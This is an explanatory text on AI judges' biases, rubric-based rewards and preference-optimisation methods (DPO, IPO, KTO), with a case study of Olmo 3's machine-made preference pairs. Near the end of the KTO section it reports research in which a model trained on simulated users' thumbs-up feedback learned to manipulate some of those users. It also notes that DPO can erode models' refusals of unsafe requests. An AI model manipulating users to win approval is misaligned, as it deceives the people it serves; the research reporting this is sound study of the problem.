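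Different judges also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies' families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli measures the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

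$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for its best member and a predicted 94 per cent if the errors had been independent.

Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets, so people share errors too, but less than these models did. Most of Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be more accurate, but their remaining errors would not necessarily be independent.

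Researchers have repeatedly found three biases in model judges, one of which is a preference for longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured this bias at 17.3 per cent for model judges and 12.9 per cent for people, so replacing people with models makes an existing human bias somewhat worse. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that wordiness affected judges of mixed text and images more than the order of the answers did.

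The order in which answers appear still affects AI judges' verdicts, though less than it did. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order for eight judges, the weakest changed its verdict in 32 per cent of cases and the newest model from the Chinese company MiniMax in 14.7 per cent. Adding harmless padding to an answer misled the weakest judge about 55 per cent of the time and the MiniMax models about 13 per cent. Developers can remove most of the effect of order by averaging the results from both orders, as Google did, but they have no equally simple fix for length, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

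Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, varies most. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, judges scored their own answers anywhere from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other judges did. A high score doesn't prove bias, because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, the judge's own text may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines whether judges favour models from their own family, therefore stresses the need to adjust for quality. In RLAIF, both answers in a pair often come from the policy, so the judge rarely sees its own writing. Self-preference would then lead the judge to prefer whichever answer sounds more like its own writing, and training would gradually move the policy towards that style.

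### Labels from a strong model, or its answers?

In Google's main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model being trained, so the smaller model may have improved because it had a stronger teacher. Training it to imitate the larger model's summaries might have worked as well, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison for general chat in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers of open models commonly trained them to imitate answers by GPT-3.5, then trained them further on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found that the preference stage could raise a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But when they had GPT-4 write the example answers, imitation alone matched or beat the two-stage process for every model they tried. Adding GPT-4's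 preferences after that improved the models little or not at all.

They explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A strong teacher mostly gives answers around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th. The student ends up near the 80th if it copies the teacher. If it learns from comparisons of its own answers instead, it improves but stays well below the 80th, because the comparisons contain almost no excellent answers to reward. The real experiments were more favourable to learning from preferences, since each pair included one of the teacher's answers.

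This is a serious objection to claims that AI feedback improves chat models, because the same model was the judge in both training and the final test, which should have favoured training on its preferences. It matters much less for Google's finding that AI labels match human ones, because both of Google's policies started from the same baseline. Google's direct RLAIF result for helpful dialogue also can't come from a stronger teacher, because the judge and the starting policy were the same model. A company training its strongest model also has no better model to copy.

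Sharma and colleagues tested how well models follow instructions, not whether they behave safely. They do not extend the result to human feedback, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would write. Still, their results suggest that a developer who can use a stronger model should collect its answers before paying for its preferences. The answers may even be cheaper, because the model has to read two answers to produce each preference label.

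### From comparisons to checklists

Developers still use AI judges to label pairs, often for DPO training. Lambert says they now also use the same judges to evaluate models and, more recently, to supply rewards based on rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. Rubrics provide a reward for tasks such as medical advice, where software can't check whether an answer is right, as it often can in mathematics or programming.

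A rubric for a parent's question about a child's fever might give 5 points for explaining when to call a doctor, 3 for mentioning fluids and −2 for recommending aspirin. The judge checks the answer against each criterion separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way of combining the verdicts, which adds the points for each good thing the answer does and each bad thing it avoids, then divides by the total available. An answer that explains when to call a doctor, leaves out fluids and avoids aspirin scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. An empty answer scores 0.2 for not recommending aspirin. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a simpler version, the share of criteria that the answer meets.

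The judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias it. A narrow question about fluids also leaves less room for style to influence the score than asking which answer is better, and developers can see which criterion an answer failed. However, every prompt needs its own rubric, which is usually written by another model. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI models reference answers to medical and scientific questions and had them write 7 to 20 criteria for each, marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

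Meta's *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that machine-written rubrics often miss important qualities, count the same one several times or reward the wrong thing. The researchers split broad criteria into narrower ones, removed faulty and duplicate ones, and reduced the weight of those that overlapped. When they trained a small model on real chat prompts, its reward rose by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubric methods. The model also improved on two separate benchmarks, which is better evidence because a higher reward may only mean that the model has learned to satisfy the judge.

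*Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which judging answers against a rubric cost only about $12 for 50 steps. The run used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The number of test answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while answers became a third shorter, so the gain did not come simply from padding. The average training score rose until the third pass through the data, then declined. A check with a different judge also suggested that answers had improved, but it was inconclusive.

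The choice of judge still matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on the same medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the model's results varied substantially depending on the judge. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers they strongly disagreed on produced better results than any single judge. That method relies on disagreement to reveal mistakes, so it doesn't help when every judge makes the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges did on 51 items.

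## Direct preference optimisation: the method and its first tests

AI judges make labels much cheaper, but standard RLAIF still uses those labels to train a reward model and then trains the policy with reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip both steps. The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution, which can be used to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss for the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a stored set of preference pairs and much the same training setup used to teach a model to imitate examples.

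### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into something to minimise, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

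$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

The bottom of this fraction is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

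The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the unlikely one earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula multiplies the unlikely answer's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to the other's, and after rescaling it rises to 45 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it rises to only 14 per cent.

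Real prompts have far too many possible answers for this calculation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. What remains is the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Training then works as it does for a reward model, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice:

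$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$ that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO.

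Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely the policy has become to give an answer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a reward of this form can replace any reward function without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither, and exactly one version of each reward function has the form DPO uses. But the proof concerns the ideal end point, which a real training run on a limited set of pairs may not reach.

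### One pair, worked through

Suppose that, relative to the reference model, training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 and lowered the rejected answer's by 1. The preferred answer is now 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.2. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.598, down from 0.693 before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical and the margin was zero.

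The gradient of the loss determines how the next update changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards. The update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength that depends on the weight. In the example the weight is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or about 0.45, compared with 0.5 at the start. It falls to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly soon stop mattering much. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. One of its summaries of a Reddit post consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" over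 and over again.

In the loss, $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. To predict that labellers will pick the preferred answer 88 per cent of the time, the policy needs a margin of 2. The two log-probabilities must move apart by 20 to reach that margin when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 4 when it is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

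### Film reviews, Reddit posts and chat

The first experiments compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

In the most controlled test, GPT-2 Large was given the opening words of film reviews and had to continue them as positive reviews. The researchers generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs from each set, and labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier. Because the classifier was also the true measure of success, they could plot how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a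 version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores as its reward. That version had no reward model error, so PPO must have been worse at the optimisation itself.

For Reddit summaries, the researchers used the human comparisons from OpenAI's earlier project and started both methods from the same 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over ones written by people 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent, at the best temperature for PPO. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is.) PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

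The researchers also asked people to compare summaries from DPO and PPO directly, and people preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54 per cent of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but 47 per cent when the prompt mentioned only how well they covered the important points. The researchers used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for their main results because it agreed better with people overall. That is a reasonable choice, but rewording the prompt changed GPT-4's result by seven points, more than the four-point difference between DPO and PPO on Reddit posts.

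The chat test, on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness, lacked a proper PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. As a stand-in, they generated 128 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well as this or better, without needing to generate 128 answers. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 rated above the preferred answers in the dataset.

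GPT-4 did not always prefer the better answer. When a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement, the answer in the dataset was to ask what the user wanted to write about. The DPO-trained model wrongly described African Americans as "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". GPT-4 chose the DPO-trained model's answer because it was more detailed.

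Together, the tests are good evidence that DPO could match PPO as people then used it on small models. They are weaker evidence that DPO was better, since PPO is hard to tune and the chat comparison was indirect.

### What DPO saves

A PPO run usually involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which steadies the updates by predicting how much reward an answer will earn. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that RLHF trains a reward model and a value function as well as the policy, whereas DPO trains only the policy. DPO therefore needs only two models in memory, the policy and the reference model. If each model has 6 billion parameters stored in two bytes apiece, DPO needs 24 gigabytes instead of 48, before counting the extra memory for training. A developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities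 once in advance, because neither that model nor the stored answers will change.

DPO also trains without generating new answers. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, but it can calculate the probability of a finished answer in a single pass. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues point out in *KTO* (2024) that RLHF is slow largely because it has to generate answers. The main drawback of DPO's approach is that the policy learns only from the stored answers. In the summary experiment, PPO also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO could not use.

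DPO is also simpler to tune than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues barely adjusted $\beta$ for the summary and chat tests, but they had to rescale PPO's rewards and search for better settings in the film review test.

DPO still needs preference labels, and it passes any errors in them on to the model it trains. If labellers or an AI judge favour long or flattering answers, DPO makes such answers more likely, just as a reward model would give them higher scores.

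The gradient weight can amplify the effect of isolated labelling errors. Suppose the policy has learned from many correctly labelled pairs to prefer one answer to another by a margin of 2, but the label for this pair is wrong. The pair then gets a weight of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 that a correctly labelled pair with the same margin would get.

### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the worked example, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 1. If they instead fall by 1 and 3 respectively, the implicit rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, so the margin is still 0.2 and the loss is still 0.598. But the preferred answer is only 37 per cent as likely as before, and the rejected answer 5 per cent. The lost probability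 has to go to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't determine which.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, such as the same sentence in different words. To find out where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. They first trained the models to give the preferred word, then applied DPO with a pair such as "No" (preferred) and "Never" (rejected). The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

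| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred word, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to words that meant the opposite. This happens because of how a model represents words. It stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each word, and makes a word more likely by moving its internal state towards that word's vector. DPO moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words share, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out,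 and the remaining direction may favour "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model identified the refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labelled as the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of prompts. DPO cut the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and the share that Gemma-2B-IT refused from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Results on new prompts were similar. The training aimed only to encourage refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

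Pairs like these are common when a reasonably well-behaved model writes both answers. Even so, Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and they suggest that displacement may usually be harmless there. Displacement is more dangerous when the preferred answer is a refusal, because the model may give a harmful answer instead.

### Attempts to prevent displacement

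Razin and colleagues developed a score that uses the model's internal representations to measure how similar two answers are. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other relative to their length, did not predict displacement. The researchers then repeated the refusal experiment using only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers, and refusals increased. Adding to the loss an imitation term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less. Filtering worked with up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more, so most of the data had to be discarded.

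*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against throwing away difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and controls the order in which the model trains on pairs of different difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and the public UltraFeedback dataset, MixDPO consistently beat two methods that add a term to DPO's loss, one of which adds the imitation term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps near-identical pairs, but uses them only as evidence of which direction of change is better and does not train on their margins.

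Other researchers trace displacement to DPO's derivation. The normalising term $Z(x)$ covers every possible answer, but once it cancels, the loss contains only the two answers in the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to this missing normalisation and adds a penalty to correct for it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues proved that DPO's loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. Under the best policy for that objective, each of those answers has at most 37 per cent of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset is at least as good. This condition nearly always holds when the dataset has two answers per prompt.

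Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with another measure of distance. In effect, the new loss, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of each answer's current probability to its starting probability. In the example where both probabilities fall, the preferred answer's fall would take 0.27 off the margin instead of 0.1, and the rejected answer's fall would add 6.0 instead of 0.3. The loss would be close to zero well before either probability fell that far, so training would do little to lower them further. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement, but its answers were only about as good as DPO's.

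*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a further remedy, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. Researchers were still publishing new fixes in September 2026, which suggests that none has solved the problem.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

A different weakness appears when labellers seem unanimous. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers answer A to answer B, the best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by

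$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60 per cent preference for answer A over answer B multiplies the odds of A by 58, and an 80 per cent preference multiplies them by about a million. At 100 per cent the factor is infinite, so the best policy never gives answer B, however large $\beta$ is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach certainty.

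Small samples make this much worse. Even if 80 per cent of people would choose A, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous.

In theory RLHF has the same problem, because its best policy is the same as DPO's. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model protects against it. Developers limit how closely the reward model fits the labels, so its scores stay finite even for pairs on which all labellers agree, and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early helps.

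Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the policy a fixed target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives its loss, which in terms of the ratio $\rho$ from DPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one should rise by a factor of $e^5$, or 148. A gap of 2, as in the worked example, is 3 short of the target, and a gap of 8 incurs the same loss for overshooting by 3. DPO always rewards a wider gap.

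Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three options and no language model. The reference policy chose each option equally often. The data contained one comparison of each pair, and one option won both of its comparisons. DPO ended up choosing that option every time, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

If the rejected answer is more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, a policy can hit IPO's fixed target exactly and still give the rejected answer a higher probability. IPO doesn't prevent displacement either, because its loss also depends only on the gap. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO.

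### KTO and single marks

DPO and IPO need paired comparisons of answers, which users rarely provide. A user normally sees one answer and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that companies generally get this kind of free feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for such data, and it needs only a good or bad mark on a single answer.

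The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. KTO scores an answer by how far its log-probability has risen since training began, $r_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and compares this with a reference point $z_0$:

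$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\big) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

The loss for each answer is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus $v$. The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KTO estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

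Suppose a user liked an answer whose log-probability has risen by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\lambda_D$ at 1 and $z_0$ at zero, $v$ is 0.525 and the loss is 0.475. If the policy has changed so much overall that $z_0$ is also 1, $v$ is 0.5, the same as before training. To improve on that, the policy has to raise the log-probability of good answers by more than $z_0$.

The two weights correct for uneven data. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and $\lambda_U$ at 1. Using a similar adjustment, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model without 90 per cent of the good examples, and it still matched or beat the same model trained with DPO on all the pairs.

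They expected single marks to be a weaker signal, which developers could offset by collecting more of them. But KTO often did better than DPO on the same data, with each pair split into one good and one bad answer. On a test of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 per cent and one trained with DPO scored 40.0 per cent. In another experiment, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those in the dataset 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the result shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO.

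KTO's treatment of noisy labels may explain part of its advantage. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs where the label contradicts what the policy has learned. KTO's gradient shrinks towards zero for any answer whose score is far from the reference point, so marks that look badly wrong have little effect on training. Correct marks that are hard to learn from may also have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better when pairs are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or when the data consists of single marks.

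KTO can still lower the probability of good and bad answers together if the learning rate is too high. When people disagree, it favours the majority, which Ethayarajh and colleagues admit conflicts with many theories of fairness. They tested it on research datasets, not on clicks from a product's users, and say it needs trials in real use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts KTO for models that write code.

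Training on thumbs-up marks reinforces whatever made users click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, researchers repeatedly ran KTO on feedback from simulated users, and the model learned to manipulate some of those users. The researchers attribute this to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO, and expect other training methods to produce the same behaviour.

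## Olmo 3: preference optimisation on machine-made pairs

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that also built Tülu 3. Ai2 published the training data, the code and a copy of each model after every stage, so outsiders can see what DPO on machine-made pairs did to the models.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through three stages after pretraining. The model first learns to imitate example answers, mostly written by other models, and then is trained with DPO on preference pairs. The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.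 For open-ended chat, which software can't check, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, much as in direct RLAIF.

DPO was the cheapest of the three stages. Each run for the 32B Think model used 64 GPUs, and trying a full range of learning rates took about 18 hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, an 18-hour run would cost about $2,300. Ai2 later extended the model's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000 at the same price. Most of those GPUs generated answers, which DPO on stored pairs doesn't need to do during training. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the pairs.

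### How Ai2 made the pairs

The recipe had developed over two years. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains several models' answers to each prompt and GPT-4's ratings of them, which gave other developers a free supply of AI-labelled pairs. Later that year, the company Hugging Face trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback with DPO and no human preference labels. Tülu 3 (2024) used 271,000 prompts, answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000.

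This recipe needs a varied pool of models to write the answers, but few open models wrote out their reasoning. For the Think models, Ai2 therefore took every preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size. Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared the two. The dataset covers 200,000 prompts, including chat, mathematics, code and science. Ai2 filtered the preferred answers, for example to remove mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because their flaws might make the contrast more useful.

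*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs that the Instruct models learned from. The same two Qwen models wrote 125,000 pairs, this time without reasoning. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 covered conversations with several turns.

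Ai2's first judged pairs for Olmo 3 worked no better than those it had used for the previous generation, OLMo 2, even though it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between the preferred and rejected ones. They then made sure that weak models always contributed answers, and chose the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows the effect on a 7B Instruct model in development.

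| Preference data used for DPO | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 |

Pairs that no judge had seen worked as well as the best judged pairs. They raised the score on a mathematics test from 65.5 to 79.1, compared with 72.6 for the best judged pairs. But they lowered the score for following exact instructions from 83.2 to 78.6, while the judged pairs lowered it only to 82.3. Training on both kinds kept the gain in mathematics and left the score for exact instructions almost unchanged, at 83.0. Scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so Ai2 treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

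In both kinds of pair, the preferred answer also tended to be longer, by more than 500 tokens in about a fifth of the pairs. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered the model's mathematics scores after DPO, but staff who read the answers almost always preferred the shorter ones. The 7B model trained this way also did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because short answers made better use of that stage's limit of 8,000 tokens.

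### Scores before and after DPO

The next table gives results for the 32B models. The final versions, which Ai2 calls Olmo 3.1, have also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Think: before DPO | Think: after DPO | Think: final | Instruct: before DPO | Instruct: after DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
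| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO improved mathematics and programming in both versions, especially in Instruct, which started from much lower scores. These gains are good evidence because software can check the answers. The large gains on AlpacaEval are harder to interpret, since a language model judges that test and half of the Instruct pairs came from a similar judge. DPO also made the Instruct model slightly less safe and the Think model slightly worse at following exact instructions.

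*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper by outside researchers, reports a similar pattern in tests of the 7B Instruct model. DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 34.3 to 50.4, while its score on IFEval, another test of following exact instructions, stayed at 80.2.

Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving DPO out. Their 7B Think model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks after imitation. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone may be chance. DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it did more than help the model solve the same problems more often.

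### Why the gap can matter more than the better answer

Before DPO, a 7B Think model in development averaged 70.3. Training it to imitate the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it to 72.9.

This is surprising, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on those benchmarks. It also seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that a strong model's answers are more useful than its preferences. Olmo 3 may have had little left to gain from imitation, because it had already imitated more than two million examples, and Ettinger and colleagues think many of these were better than the new answers.

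Geng and colleagues had proposed an explanation called delta learning. They argue that a model can improve by learning from two answers that are both worse than its own, provided that the preferred one is better in some consistent way. The difference between the answers indicates how the model should change, even if neither is good enough to imitate.

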